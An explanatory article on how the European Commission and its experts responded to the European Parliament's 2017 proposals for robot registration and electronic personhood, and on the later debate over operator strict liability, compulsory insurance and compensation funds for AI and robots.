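# The European Commission's response to proposals for robot registration and electronic personhood

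## What the Parliament asked for in 2017 and how the Commission first replied

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on civil liability for robots. The Commission is the European Union's executive and, with few exceptions, the only body that can propose EU legislation. The Parliament also wanted a Union-wide register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It asked the Commission to consider the idea that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", themselves responsible for making good the damage they cause.

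The Commission never proposed electronic personality, or a register in the form the Parliament had in mind. But it did ask a group of outside experts to examine liability. They reported in 2019, and in 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in October 2025.

### The rules that already applied

Civil liability is the law on who has to pay when someone suffers damage. Under fault liability, people pay only if they acted negligently or intentionally, and the victim normally has to prove it. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, because the defendant pays for being responsible for a risk, such as keeping a car on the road, or for a defective product. Most EU countries treat fault as the general rule and keep strict liability for special cases, which vary by country.

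The EU had harmonised one part of this with the Product Liability Directive of 1985. Under the directive, a producer whose defective product injures people or damages their private property has to compensate them, even if it was not negligent. The victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two.

Finding the cause of harm may be manageable when a kettle catches fire. It could be much harder with a machine that keeps learning after it is sold, because the harm might come from a defect, from something the owner taught the machine, or from something it learned on its own. In the recitals of its resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament argued that the existing rules would not cover such cases. It reasoned that robots that learn from their own experience behave in ways nobody can foresee, and that a victim might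 then find no identifiable party who had to pay.

### What the resolution requested

Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg Social Democrat, steered the text through the Parliament as rapporteur for its Legal Affairs Committee. Under paragraph 1, a smart robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, adapts its behaviour to that environment, has at least a minor physical body, and is not alive. Learning from experience is an optional criterion. Members left the exact definitions to the Commission, but the requirement of a body excludes pure software. A trading algorithm that bankrupted its user would not qualify, however autonomous it was, but a fairly simple robot vacuum cleaner might.

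Parliament made some requests more forcefully than others, and the wording differs between the body of the resolution and its annex. The annex matters because, in paragraph 65, Parliament formally requests a directive that follows the annex's recommendations.

| Request | Paragraph | Wording in the body | Wording in the annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot register | 2 | "should", where necessary for specific categories | "should" |
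| "Black box" | 12 | "should" | No black box; access to code and data after accidents |
| EU agency for robotics and AI | 16 | Commission to "consider" it | Only a possible manager of the register |
| Compulsory insurance | 57, 59(a) | A "possible solution", to explore | "should" |
| Compensation fund | 58, 59(b) to (d) | "could" supplement insurance | "should" |
| Electronic personality | 59(f) | To explore, "in the long run" | Absent |

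In the annex, members said the register was meant to make robots traceable and to make their other recommendations easier to carry out. The second purpose is clearer from paragraph 59, under which each robot would have an individual number in a Union register. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up the fund behind it, the names and functions of those who had paid in, and the limits of the fund's liability for damage to property. The register was therefore partly a component of the compensation scheme and would be less useful without a fund.

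In a different part of the resolution, on ethics and transparency, the Parliament asked for advanced robots to carry a black box that records data on every transaction they perform, including the logic that contributed to their decisions. It also wanted investigators to have access to source code, input data and construction details after an accident.

Members modelled their proposal for robot insurance on motor insurance, with one difference. Motor insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas robot insurance would have to cover every potentially responsible party in the chain. The compensation fund would pay where no insurance cover existed, and might have other uses. Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contributed to it might receive limited liability in return. Members asked the Commission to consider whether to have one general fund or a separate fund for each category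 of robot, and whether to charge a single fee on sale or periodic payments over the robot's life.

In paragraph 59(f), the European Parliament raised the possibility of treating robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This was the last in a list of options whose implications it wanted the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" when assessing the impact of a future law. It did not ask the Commission to create the status. In paragraph 56, it stated that "at least at the present stage the responsibility must lie with a human", wording that allowed for a different rule later. It wanted that human responsibility to be proportional to the instructions given to the robot and to its degree of autonomy, so that the longer a robot's training, the greater the responsibility of its trainer. Electronic personality does not appear in the annex, so it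 was never part of the directive that the Parliament formally requested.

Sources give different counts for the final vote. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for eu wide liability rules* (2017) reports 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, while the European Parliament's procedural summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, reports 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. One of these counts may come from a vote on an amendment or a single paragraph, since the Parliament's Polish-language minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list 28 separate roll-call votes on the Delvaux report. In both counts, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one.

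The Parliament acted under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to request a legislative proposal but leaves the decision to the Commission, so even a large majority did not oblige the Commission to propose legislation. EU Reporter noted that the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. That duty hardly applied to electronic personality, because the Parliament had not formally requested a proposal to create that status.

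### The first answers, in the chamber and in writing

The Commission first replied in the plenary debate of 15 February, the day before the vote. The European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki (debata)* (2017), the verbatim record of that debate, records Carlos Moedas, the Commissioner for research, speaking on behalf of his colleague Věra Jourová. He began with the law that already covered robots, including EU rules on machinery, product safety and personal data. He acknowledged that the complexity of digital technology makes it hard to determine who is liable and to what extent. He said the Commission was consulting on liability for autonomous systems and evaluating the Product Liability Directive. He promised no new legislation, saying the proposals needed wider consultation and in-depth analysis before the Commission could draw conclusions.

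Moedas spoke twice and mentioned neither electronic personality nor a register, although other speakers had raised both. Michał Boni, speaking shortly before Moedas, wanted it to be possible to register and monitor all artificial intelligence. Dita Charanzová called the belief that robots are human "pure science fiction" and urged members to reject electronic persons. Jiří Pospíšil objected that European law, with its Roman roots, has recognised natural and legal persons for two thousand years, and that a new kind of person needed far more debate. Marijana Petir feared that the status would release producers and owners from responsibility. In his closing speech, Moedas thanked Charanzová by name for raising regulation but did not address her point about electronic persons.

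Delvaux spoke last and addressed legal personality, which she called the question that annoys people. She said her report nowhere states that robots should receive it; the report asks the Commission to examine the legal solutions under discussion, with a view to liability and compensation. She was surprised that a parliament would refuse to debate ideas already current in books and schools of thought.

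The Commission's written reply followed on 16 May 2017. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's legislative files, lists it as SP(2017)310. According to a summary by lawyers at Covington & Burling in the National Law Review, the Commission clearly refused one request, saying it did not consider an EU agency for robotics necessary and offering a high-level advisory body instead.

According to the lawyers' summary, the Commission planned to study most of the other points further. It would evaluate how far the Product Liability Directive could apply to advanced robots. It would also assess risk-based liability, which falls on the person who created a risk or was able to manage it. The lawyers mention insurance only for autonomous cars, a much narrower field than the Parliament had in mind.

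The lawyers reported no answer on the register or on electronic personality. This is only weak evidence that the Commission gave none, since a short summary for industry readers could easily omit both. They did report that the Commission wanted to decide whether common definitions of robots were necessary for regulation. This matters for the register because members had wanted registration to be based on a classification of robots, and the Commission was not yet convinced that it needed one.

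### The communication of April 2018

The Commission set out its broader policy on 25 April 2018 in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a communication, which is a policy statement without legal force. Most of it concerns investment, data and skills. Its subject was also wider than the Parliament's, because its definition of artificial intelligence included systems that consist purely of software, such as voice assistants and search engines, and treated advanced robots as one of several examples of AI in hardware. A scheme built around numbered physical machines fits awkwardly with so broad a definition.

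The Commission addressed liability in a short passage on the legal framework, writing that AI, and autonomous decision-making in particular, "requires a reflection about the suitability of some established rules". It observed that advanced robots may act in ways nobody envisaged when they first went into operation, so both general and sector-specific rules might need review. It was assessing whether national and EU liability rules were still fit for purpose. By mid-2019, it promised to issue guidance on interpreting the Product Liability Directive and a report on possible gaps in the liability and safety rules for AI, connected devices and robotics, but it did not promise a law.

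In its communication, the European Commission acknowledged the Parliament's 2017 resolution in half a sentence, as "wide-ranging recommendations", and did not mention electronic personality or a robot register.

In April 2018 the Commission published a general AI policy without taking a position on robot registration or electronic personhood. Its silence was not necessarily a rejection, because the Parliament had asked it to examine these options while assessing the impact of a future law, and the Commission had not yet proposed one. It may instead have postponed the question or simply lacked interest.

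### What the Commission's staff thought

A staff working document on liability, SWD(2018) 137, accompanied the communication and covered the subject in much more depth. It stated that its views were the analysis of the Commission's services and "do not constitute political commitments". It described the 2017 resolution simply as a call for updated liability rules.

Much of the document analyses hypothetical accidents. In one, an autonomous delivery drone falls from the sky. Where national aviation law makes the operator strictly liable, the victim only has to prove that the drone caused the damage. A victim who sues the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive has to prove a defect, but freak weather or a cyber-attack could equally have caused the crash. In another example, an application switches off a smoke detector to save energy and the house burns down. The detector, thermostat,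 application and internet connection may all come from different companies, and the more complex the system, the harder it is for the homeowner to find what failed.

The staff then asked whether older rules on guardians and animals could fit autonomous machines. Several European legal systems make owners liable for their animals because animals are unpredictable, and make parents or teachers liable for children unless they can show that they could not have prevented the harm. The staff took it as obvious that AI is neither human nor animal, but they were interested in the shared element of autonomy, since a robot is supposed to act without supervision. Under the animal comparison, a person would be liable for what the robot does, rather than the robot itself.

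The comparison is hard to apply because some of these rules let defendants escape liability by showing that they did everything they reasonably could. Suppose a robot's owner follows the producer's instructions, maintains the machine and installs every update, and the robot injures someone anyway. The owner would not be liable, and the victim might get no compensation. The staff asked what such an owner could have done to avoid the damage. This is an argument for strict liability, which applies whether or not the owner could have avoided it. They noted that there was no general strict liability rule for AI systems, and called the choice between fault and strict liability a fundamental question to explore. They also raised the possibility of compulsory insurance, as for cars, without recommending it.

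### The Expert Group

The Commission referred these questions to an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, for which it had sought members through a public call. The group worked in two formations. One dealt with the Product Liability Directive and its concepts, such as "producer", "product" and "defect". The other, the New Technologies Formation, examined whether national and European liability rules as a whole would help new technologies spread by giving investors stability and users a reason for trust. The staff's questions about guardians, strict liability, the burden of proof and insurance fell within its mandate.

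The New Technologies Formation, called "the Expert Group" here, had 16 members. The Commission set up the group and gave it its questions, but the members worked independently and reached their own conclusions. Their report, delivered in November 2019, was non-binding advice. In it, they directly answered the question of legal personality for machines, which Moedas and the 2018 communication had not done.

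## Why the Commission's experts rejected legal personality for machines

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concluded that autonomous systems do not need legal personality "for the purposes of liability" (key finding 8). Their reasoning takes up less than two pages and is mostly about money. They mentioned that personality for machines might raise ethical issues, but did not pursue them.

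### A person with duties but no assets

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties in law. The experts pointed out that personality can be partial. A child is a legal person, but the law may treat children differently from adults. A company can sue, own property, run up debts and commit crimes, although it has fewer rights than a human being. Robots would not need all the rights of a company, and in theory they could have only duties, such as paying for the damage they cause.

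If a court ordered a robot to pay €10,000 and the robot owned nothing, the victim would receive nothing. The experts therefore thought that any new legal personality would have to come with funds, and they saw difficulties with both ways of providing them.

Assigning a fixed sum to a robot caps liability at that sum. Victims with larger losses would then try to sue the people behind the robot. When a court disregards a company's separate personality and makes its owners pay, it "pierces the corporate veil". The experts called the equivalent for robots "piercing the electronic veil".

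The alternative is for the robot to acquire its own assets. It would then need the legal capacity to make transactions, and lawmakers would have to decide how it could make them. The experts did not list the problems, but one would presumably be who could bind the robot to a contract. This would require a lot of new law just to compensate accident victims.

### The driverless car

In Illustration 5, the experts imagine a fully autonomous car that is liable for accidents instead of its operator, the person who controls the risk of running it and benefits from doing so. Victims would receive compensation only if somebody insured the car or gave it assets, and the experts wrote "who?" in brackets after each possibility.

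The experts used no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the car holds €500,000 and injures a pedestrian whose losses come to €800,000. The car pays everything it has, and if the law stops there, the pedestrian bears the remaining €300,000. If the pedestrian can recover that amount from the person who benefits from the car, that person is liable after all, and the pedestrian has had to make two claims. The car also has no money left, so the next victim gets nothing from it unless someone provides more.

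Now suppose the car holds €800,000 or has insurance for that amount. The pedestrian receives full compensation, but the money still comes from whoever funded the car or paid the premiums. The result is the same as if the operator had been liable and insured. The experts wrote that giving the car legal personality would then be "a mere formality".

This argument against legal personality is strong for a car with one obvious operator, but less conclusive for a machine that a dozen firms run together, where much of the victim's problem may be finding the right defendant.

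### Can harm be traced to someone?

The experts' argument also depends on their belief that harm from even fully autonomous technology is "generally reducible" to risks that the law can attribute to existing people or organisations. Where it is not, they preferred to direct new laws at individuals rather than create a new category of person. The European Parliament had argued nearly the opposite in recital AF of its 2017 resolution, which said that the traditional rules could not identify who has to pay once a robot takes its own decisions.

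The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a victim can know who created a risk without knowing what caused the accident. A delivery robot might gradually learn to save time by cutting across a cycle path, and injure a cyclist. If engineers found no defect and the delivery firm had followed every instruction, the cyclist would probably lose under fault liability, much as the Parliament feared. But it would still be clear which firm sent the robot out and earned money from it. If that firm were strictly liable, the cyclist would not have to show what caused the robot's behaviour.

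The Parliament had partly conceded this in recital AD of the same resolution, where it noted that a robot's manufacturer, operator, owner or user could be strictly liable for the robot's behaviour. If that is true, it is hard to see why recital AF should follow.

The experts' premise has a weakness because it partly describes the law as they wanted it to be. They thought existing law gave victims at least basic protection, but they also found that some might receive too little compensation or none. In their summary, they wrote that harm from autonomous systems "can and should be attributable to existing persons or bodies". The word "should" is important because strict liability for operators was far from universal in Europe. If legislators ignored the experts' other advice, some victims would still have nobody to sue successfully.

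Legal personality would not necessarily help those victims. It might help if a drone injured someone and its operator had disappeared, since the victim could still collect from money held in the drone's name. But a compensation fund could make the same payment without making the drone a legal person.

The experts also limited their finding to liability. They expressly took no position on company law, including whether an AI could sit on a company's board. They saw "currently no need" for machines to have legal personality, which leaves room for a different answer later.

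### The open letter of 2018

The experts said that even the Parliament's tentative request had proved "highly controversial", and cited an open letter to the Commission. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote the letter in spring 2018, while the Commission was drafting its communication on AI. In her call for signatures, which appears in SIDO Lyon's *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, she warned that the communication "could include a legal personality for autonomous robots".

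Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, counted 156 signatories from 14 countries in April, including computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. One signatory, writing in RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), put the number at 257 by 8 June. It is unclear whether the letter contributed to the communication's omission of electronic personality, since nothing shows that the Commission had planned to include the idea.

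The signatories supported European rules on robotics, but called an electronic person "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", in the English wording that Euronews (2018) quoted. They thought the proposal rested on a mistaken belief that nobody could prove liability for damage caused by self-learning robots. They attributed this belief to an overestimate of what robots could do, influenced in part by science fiction.

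They then went through the legal models on which a robot's status might draw. The full text in UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* gives a separate objection to each:

- Under the model of a natural person, a robot would acquire human rights, such as rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
- The model of a company presupposes human beings who represent and direct it, and the signatories thought a robot had none.
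- A trust, in which a trustee manages assets for someone else's benefit, is complicated and still needs a human trustee.

The objection about human rights is the weakest, at least against what the Parliament had suggested. A status made up only of duties would give a robot no right to dignity or pay, and companies have been legal persons for centuries without becoming citizens. The objection about companies is stronger, but it depends on a robot having nobody to represent it. The Parliament had suggested a public register naming the people who paid into each robot's fund, so there could well be such people.

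Nevejans's worry was more practical. With legal personhood, Nevejans told Delcker, "we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who also signed, called the Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Their objection is close to the Expert Group's point about caps. If a manufacturer can put €500,000 into a robot and owe nothing more, it has less reason to spend money on preventing an €800,000 accident.

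The signatory writing on the RENFORCE Blog raised two further difficulties after a seminar at Utrecht University. First, the EU might lack the power to create such a status. It can harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market, but an entirely new civil law regime for robots would be hard to fit under that power. Second, it was unclear how to decide which machines are autonomous. The resolution defined autonomy as taking and implementing decisions independently of external control, but somebody has to build every robot, and even a very simple program takes decisions in a loose sense. A court would need a clearer test to decide which robots were persons.

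Delvaux replied in April 2018 that the signatories had read only part of her text, which asked only for a study, as Hansens reported in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. Although she was the politician most closely associated with electronic persons, she did not favour them as a solution and preferred to make the person best placed to prevent a risk responsible for it.

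### The case for a company-like status

Supporters of the idea mostly compared it to the legal personality of companies. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that robots should have some sort of personality "like companies have", and that this would not mean a robot was conscious or could marry. On this view, legal personality is a tool that should be judged only by whether it is useful.

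The most careful version of the argument for legal personality is in Bertolini (2020), *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study that the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee requested. Andrea Bertolini, a professor of private law in Pisa, agreed with much of what the critics had said. He regarded machines as products and did not think that intelligence or autonomy was a reason to give them rights. He also argued that liability could not deter a machine, because a machine does not fear punishment and destroying it would only hurt its owner. He even accepted that, in theory, one can always find a human who might be responsible.

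But finding that human being may be slow and expensive. If a service that depends on a hardware maker, two software developers and a data provider injures someone, the victim may have to work out which of them was at fault and under which rules. Bertolini suggested the law could treat the system as a fictional entity in which all the contributors take part. The victim would sue the entity, which would pay through insurance. The contributors could then settle the cost among themselves, for example by reducing the profits of the firm that supplied the faulty part.

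He saw other possible uses. Companies must register and disclose information about themselves, and similar duties could reveal who has a financial interest in an AI system. His example was high-frequency trading, in which programs place many orders within fractions of a second and may worsen a market collapse. An entity with its own assets could also collect a system's income and use it to pay claims.

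Bertolini called the Expert Group's objection about liability caps and veil-piercing "erroneous". He argued that people can abuse almost any legal rule, and that courts already deal with owners who hide behind companies. Lawmakers could require a bond or insurance to ensure that the entity can pay. International conventions already cap liability for nuclear accidents and for damage that aircraft cause on the ground. A cap may even be necessary if a useful technology would otherwise be uninsurable.

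This shows that a cap is not a decisive objection in itself, but it does not really answer Illustration 5. In the nuclear and aviation examples, the law limits the liability of an existing operator without turning the reactor or aircraft into a person. Lawmakers can therefore create a cap backed by insurance without creating electronic personality.

The argument from simplicity is better, because it applies where Illustration 5 is weakest. Bertolini accepted that the firms could set up an ordinary company together, but noted that they might not want to, since the maker of a microprocessor may prefer not to share profits and liabilities with a software developer. Electronic personality could force them into a shared entity. For some of these cases, the experts instead proposed making firms that together provide a closely connected system jointly liable, so that the victim could claim the full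 amount from any of them. A compulsory entity would add a common pool of assets and a public record of who is behind the system. Whether this justifies creating a new kind of person probably depends on the technology, and Bertolini's main complaint was that the experts had given one answer for all technologies.

He thought other legal tools were preferable for most existing applications, if not all, and did not claim to have found a technology that needed the status now. In practice, his conclusion for 2020 was therefore close to the Expert Group's "currently no need", although he was much more open to exceptions.

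### The Parliament's change of position and the Commission's silence

The Parliament elected in 2019 sided with the experts. In paragraph 7 of its resolution of 20 October 2020, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, it noted that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Recital 6 of the regulation that members wanted the Commission to propose, set out in the annex, provides that any change in the law should start by clarifying that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to its procedural summary.

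Members still worried about opaque machines, and in the same paragraph they accepted that it might be impossible in practice to trace a harmful action to a specific human input or design decision. In 2017 this had made them doubt whether the ordinary rules could identify anyone who had to pay. By 2020 they thought the law could get around the problem by making the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable, which is essentially the experts' answer to recital AF.

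The Parliament's resolution on intellectual property, adopted the same day, also specified that AI should not have legal personality, as Lexgo's *European Parliament proposal for a future-oriented civil liability framework* noted. Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argued in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* that the Parliament was wrong to refuse.

The Commission itself seems never to have rejected electronic personality. It published the experts' report with a notice that the text "reflects the views only of the authors". In January 2020 a journalist predicted in Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments' regarding liability* that the Commission "may well turn a deaf ear" to the idea. The lawyers who summarised the written reply of May 2017 mentioned no refusal. After October 2020 the Commission had little reason to issue one, because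 the Parliament was no longer asking for electronic personality.

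## Who should pay: operator liability, insurance and compensation funds

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies rejected legal personality for machines, so it had to say which people or firms should pay for the harm machines cause. For the more dangerous machines, it mainly recommended strict liability for the operator.

### Which machines would qualify

The experts argued for strict liability on the grounds of equal treatment. Many European countries already impose it for dangers such as cars and aircraft, and the experts thought a person hurt by a comparable danger should have the same protection. They did not consider a technology's novelty a good enough reason. Under key finding 9, strict liability is appropriate if, for example, a technology operates in "non-private environments" and may typically cause significant harm. Whether harm is significant depends on how often it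 may happen and how severe it may be.

For the time being, they had strict liability in mind mainly for things that move in public spaces, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots on pavements. They referred to a minimum weight and speed but gave no figures. A surgical robot may not qualify, even if AI controls it, because it stays in one place and endangers few people, and the patient can usually rely on a contract. They treated industrial robots similarly, since factory staff often have workers' compensation, and thought that smart home appliances would typically fall outside strict liability.

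In Illustration 6, a robot that carries heavy parts around a factory leaves the building after its sensors fail and runs into a passer-by on the street. The experts thought the passer-by should be able to claim from the factory without proving fault, even if the country's motor vehicle rules do not cover such a robot. A worker hit by the same robot indoors would presumably claim workers' compensation. The case for strict liability therefore depends partly on who the victim is.

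### Why the operator

The experts discussed at length whether to make the producer strictly liable, or the machine's owner, user or keeper. Human error causes most car accidents today, but they expected malfunctioning technology to cause most accidents involving driverless cars. The producer could then prevent accidents most cheaply. But the owner still decides when and where to use the car, and benefits from it. Owners would also still pay if the producer were liable, because the producer would add the cost of insurance to the car's price.

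The Commission's expert group on liability chose the term "operator" because it found the traditional terms unhelpful for machines that several people control at once. An operator both controls the machine and benefits from its use, and control can mean anything from switching it on to choosing its next task. As machines become more autonomous, the person who starts them controls less of what follows, and a firm that keeps updating the algorithms may have more influence than that person.

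Illustration 7 applies the distinction between frontend and backend operators to a driverless car. The frontend operator is the private owner, who decides whether to take the car shopping or on a business trip. The backend operator is the manufacturer or another company that supplies cloud navigation, updates the maps and software, and decides when the car needs maintenance. That company benefits too, perhaps from the car's data, from fees, or from a purchase price that includes years of support.

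Strict liability would fall on whichever operator, frontend or backend, has more control over the risk. The experts expected this to be the frontend operator "very often". But if the backend operator of a self-driving car keeps enough continuous control, it should pay even when an individual owns the car. In a robotaxi service, one company may fill both roles.

The Commission's expert group on liability preferred control to benefit as the deciding test of who is liable, because benefit is often hard to quantify. But control may not be much easier to measure. Suppose the owner of a self-driving car sends it out in heavy snow, and it misreads the road after a faulty map update from the company that runs its software. Both the owner and the company are operators who contributed to the risk, and a pedestrian hit by the car could easily sue the wrong one.

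The experts saw this problem and wanted legislators to decide in advance who would be liable. For cars at automation levels 4 and 5, which can drive without human help in at least some conditions, they suggested holding liable the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national registry. The provider would buy the insurance and pass on the premiums in its fees. If several firms shared the backend role, one would have to be designated as the operator of each car. This rule is much more workable than having courts compare degrees of control after every crash.

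An operator who paid could still seek reimbursement from others who contributed to the risk, such as the producer. The experts also wanted legislators to reconsider old defences. Some national traffic laws assume a car has a driver, or excuse unavoidable accidents. If the defence for unavoidable accidents were kept unchanged, an operator might escape liability by arguing that nobody could have prevented the car's decision.

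### When insurance should be compulsory

Strict liability is of little use to a victim if the operator has no money. Under key finding 33, compulsory insurance is more suitable when potential harm is more frequent or severe, and when operators are less able to pay victims themselves. The Expert Group considered transport one of the sectors best suited to compulsory insurance, because motor insurance has worked well.

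However, they opposed making insurance compulsory automatically. A large firm may be able to cover its expected losses from its own funds. More seriously, insurers may refuse to cover a new technology because they lack the experience to calculate its risks. If the law requires insurance before anyone can use a new type of drone, and nobody will insure it, the drone cannot fly legally, and insurers get no accident data from which to calculate a premium.

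As partial remedies, the experts suggested that legislators could cap liability, which gives insurers a known maximum loss, or accept other financial security in place of insurance. These measures might not be enough for catastrophic losses, and the state might have to share the risk, as it does for nuclear power plants in the United States. Where insurance is compulsory and the risks resemble those of road traffic, the experts thought victims should perhaps be able to claim directly from the insurer, which could then recover the money from whoever was liable.

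### A fund for the gaps

The experts gave compensation funds a small role. Under key finding 34, a fund may help victims who have a valid claim but cannot get it paid. The experts saw no need for new funds to compensate victims of new technologies in general if strict and fault liability work properly. But they advised setting up a fund for accidents caused by uninsured or unidentified machines wherever insurance is compulsory.

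Their model was Article 10 of the EU's Motor Insurance Directive, under which a national body compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. If a drone dropped a parcel on someone's head and flew away, the victim would have a good claim against the operator but would not know who that was.

Hacking raises a similar problem, because victims often cannot identify the hacker. The experts suggested that state compensation schemes for victims of violent crime also cover people who suffer serious personal injuries from comparable cybercrimes.

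In 2017 the Parliament had suggested a broader fund, whose contributors might receive limited liability in return. The experts supported the part that would pay where there was no insurance. They mentioned the broader idea only in a footnote and did not adopt it.

Limiting contributors' liability creates moral hazard, as does assigning a fixed sum to a robot, because people take less care when somebody else bears the cost. If every manufacturer pays the same fee, the careful ones also subsidise the careless ones. A fund on the motor insurance model creates less moral hazard because the operator remains liable.

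Andrea Bertolini, who had defended a company-like status for some machines, wanted funds to do much more. He and Francesca Episcopo, another legal scholar, argued that insurance may fail when a technology has too few users or its risks are too hard to calculate. A tax-financed fund could then be the better tool, particularly for technology that helps people with disabilities. This is a good answer to the problem of the grounded drone, at least where the technology serves a strong public interest. But taxpayers would bear a cost that the experts wanted the operator to bear.

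### The line between high and low risk

Bertolini and Episcopo also called the experts' way of deciding which machines should be subject to strict liability circular, because the experts never specified how severe or frequent harm had to be. A firm might learn which kind of liability applied to it only in court, after an accident. There may also be little data for estimating the risk of a new technology.

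They also thought the emphasis on movement and public places was misguided. A smart home device could start a fire that kills the owner's guests, who never agreed to the risk. Software that trades on financial markets or diagnoses patients can do serious damage without moving. If strict liability applies only to severe harm, suing may cost people with small losses more than they could win.

Legislators can best answer the objection about uncertainty by publishing a list. If the law names delivery robots and drones above a certain weight, their operators know that it applies to them. The experts had already asked legislators to define who would be liable and when. Bertolini and Episcopo anticipated this reply and objected that a complete list would make the general definition superfluous. That seems a minor drawback, since legislators still need a criterion for deciding what to list.

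A list does not resolve the objection about the guests in the burning house. The guests might have a claim against the device's producer, but they would normally have to prove a defect. The experts' reasons for excluding surgical robots do not apply to the guests, who have no contract and no workers' compensation. The critics are probably right on this point, although fires in homes may be too rare to meet the experts' test of significant harm.

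### The Commission's questions and the Parliament's draft

In its February 2020 *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (COM(2020) 64), the Commission took up the experts' idea only by asking whether, and how far, AI applications with a "specific risk profile" needed strict liability. Its examples included driverless vehicles, drones and delivery robots, as well as services that guide traffic or manage power distribution.

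The Commission also asked about a possible obligation to buy "available insurance", modelled on motor insurance. The word "available" may be a response to the experts' warning, since an obligation limited to insurance that exists would not ground a drone that nobody will insure. It did not ask about a compensation fund.

The European Parliament went much further in October 2020 and drafted a complete regulation. Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable, except in cases of force majeure (extraordinary events beyond anyone's control). They could not escape liability by showing they had taken care or by blaming the system's autonomy. Operators of other AI systems would still be liable only if they were at fault, but they would have to prove that they were not.

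The draft called for an exhaustive list of high-risk systems, which the Commission would review at least every six months. Members left the Commission to write the list, so they did not have to decide whether to include delivery robots or surgical robots. In paragraph 21 of the resolution, they also called for strict liability for an unlisted system that had repeatedly caused serious harm, which made the list a less certain guide to liability. If the Commission then added the system to the list, the listing would apply retroactively from the first such incident.

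Where a system had several operators, all of them would be jointly liable and would divide the cost among themselves according to how much control each had. The victim would not have to compare the operators' control, as the experts' rule might require. However, the draft left out backend operators whose liability the Product Liability Directive already covered. If a carmaker ran the cloud service for a privately owned driverless car, the victim would have to prove a defect to recover from the carmaker. The private owner would be strictly liable if such cars were on the list. This is nearly the opposite of what the experts had suggested for highly automated cars.

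Members made insurance compulsory for high-risk systems and capped what operators would owe at €2 million for death or injury, and €1 million for damage to property or for serious immaterial harm that led to economic loss. If one accident injured several people, they would share the €2 million. Five pedestrians with losses of €800,000 each would therefore receive €400,000 each under the regulation. They could still bring other claims, for example against the producer of a defective machine.

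The European Parliament had become more cautious about compensation funds since 2017. It said that an EU-level scheme funded with public money was "not the right way" to fill gaps in insurance, and wanted the Commission to work with insurers on affordable policies instead. It left room for temporary national funds in exceptional cases, such as an accident whose losses far exceeded the caps, or harm from a dangerous system that nobody had yet classified or insured. Parliament had dropped the idea of limiting liability in return for contributions, although the caps gave operators some of the same protection. Members also chose a different solution from the experts for hacking, under which the operator would have to pay if the hacker was untraceable or had no money.

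### Why the Commission put off the decision

When the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, it left out both strict liability for operators and compulsory insurance. The reasons are in its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), a staff working document that compared three options. The first would make fault easier to prove. The second would also impose strict liability for a few risky uses of AI, possibly with compulsory insurance. The third, a compromise that the staff recommended, would make fault easier to prove immediately and review the need for the other measures later. None of the options included a compensation fund.

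Commission staff examined a version of strict liability close to the experts' idea. It might apply to autonomous vehicles and drones, but probably not to stationary robots in confined places. Unlike the experts and the Parliament, the staff would have limited it to professional operators, because they thought consumers had little influence over highly autonomous systems. They expected national law to cover most of the remaining cases, since almost all EU countries already have strict liability for cars.

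The Commission staff's main difficulty was deciding what to regulate. Most of the relevant products were not yet on the market, so they did not think they could define the risky ones precisely enough. This mattered especially for insurance, because a firm has to know before it enters a market whether it needs a policy. The staff were also unsure that strict liability was necessary, since making claims easier to prove might be enough to protect victims. Strict liability could also produce odd results, because it might apply to an AI-driven machine while only fault liability applied to an ordinary machine that does the same job.

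Insurers also said they had too little accident data. Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, called compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI counterproductive. The staff hoped that waiting would let data accumulate and premiums settle, though they noted that some insurers were already developing policies for AI.

Business opposition also mattered. In the public consultation, 59 of 84 business respondents opposed minimum harmonisation of strict liability, under which the EU would set minimum rules and member states could adopt stricter ones, but 68 of 88 citizens supported full harmonisation, with the same rules in every member state.

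Cost is very unlikely to have been the deciding factor. The staff estimated that strict liability with compulsory insurance, combined with easier rules of proof, would add between €12.4 million and €37.6 million a year to liability premiums across the EU. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of one per cent of the existing total, which was more than €42 billion. The estimates rest on very little data, but they would have to be far too low for the increase to be significant. The staff also accepted that strict liability might compensate victims more effectively than easier rules of proof.

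The argument about definitions is more persuasive for unfamiliar machines than for the obvious ones. The staff could name drones and driverless vehicles as likely candidates, and the list they had considered, which the Commission could update, could have started with those two. Existing national laws would have made such a list less useful for cars, but the protection of people hit by delivery robots would still have varied between countries. The staff acknowledged that any gap in the law would remain while they collected evidence.

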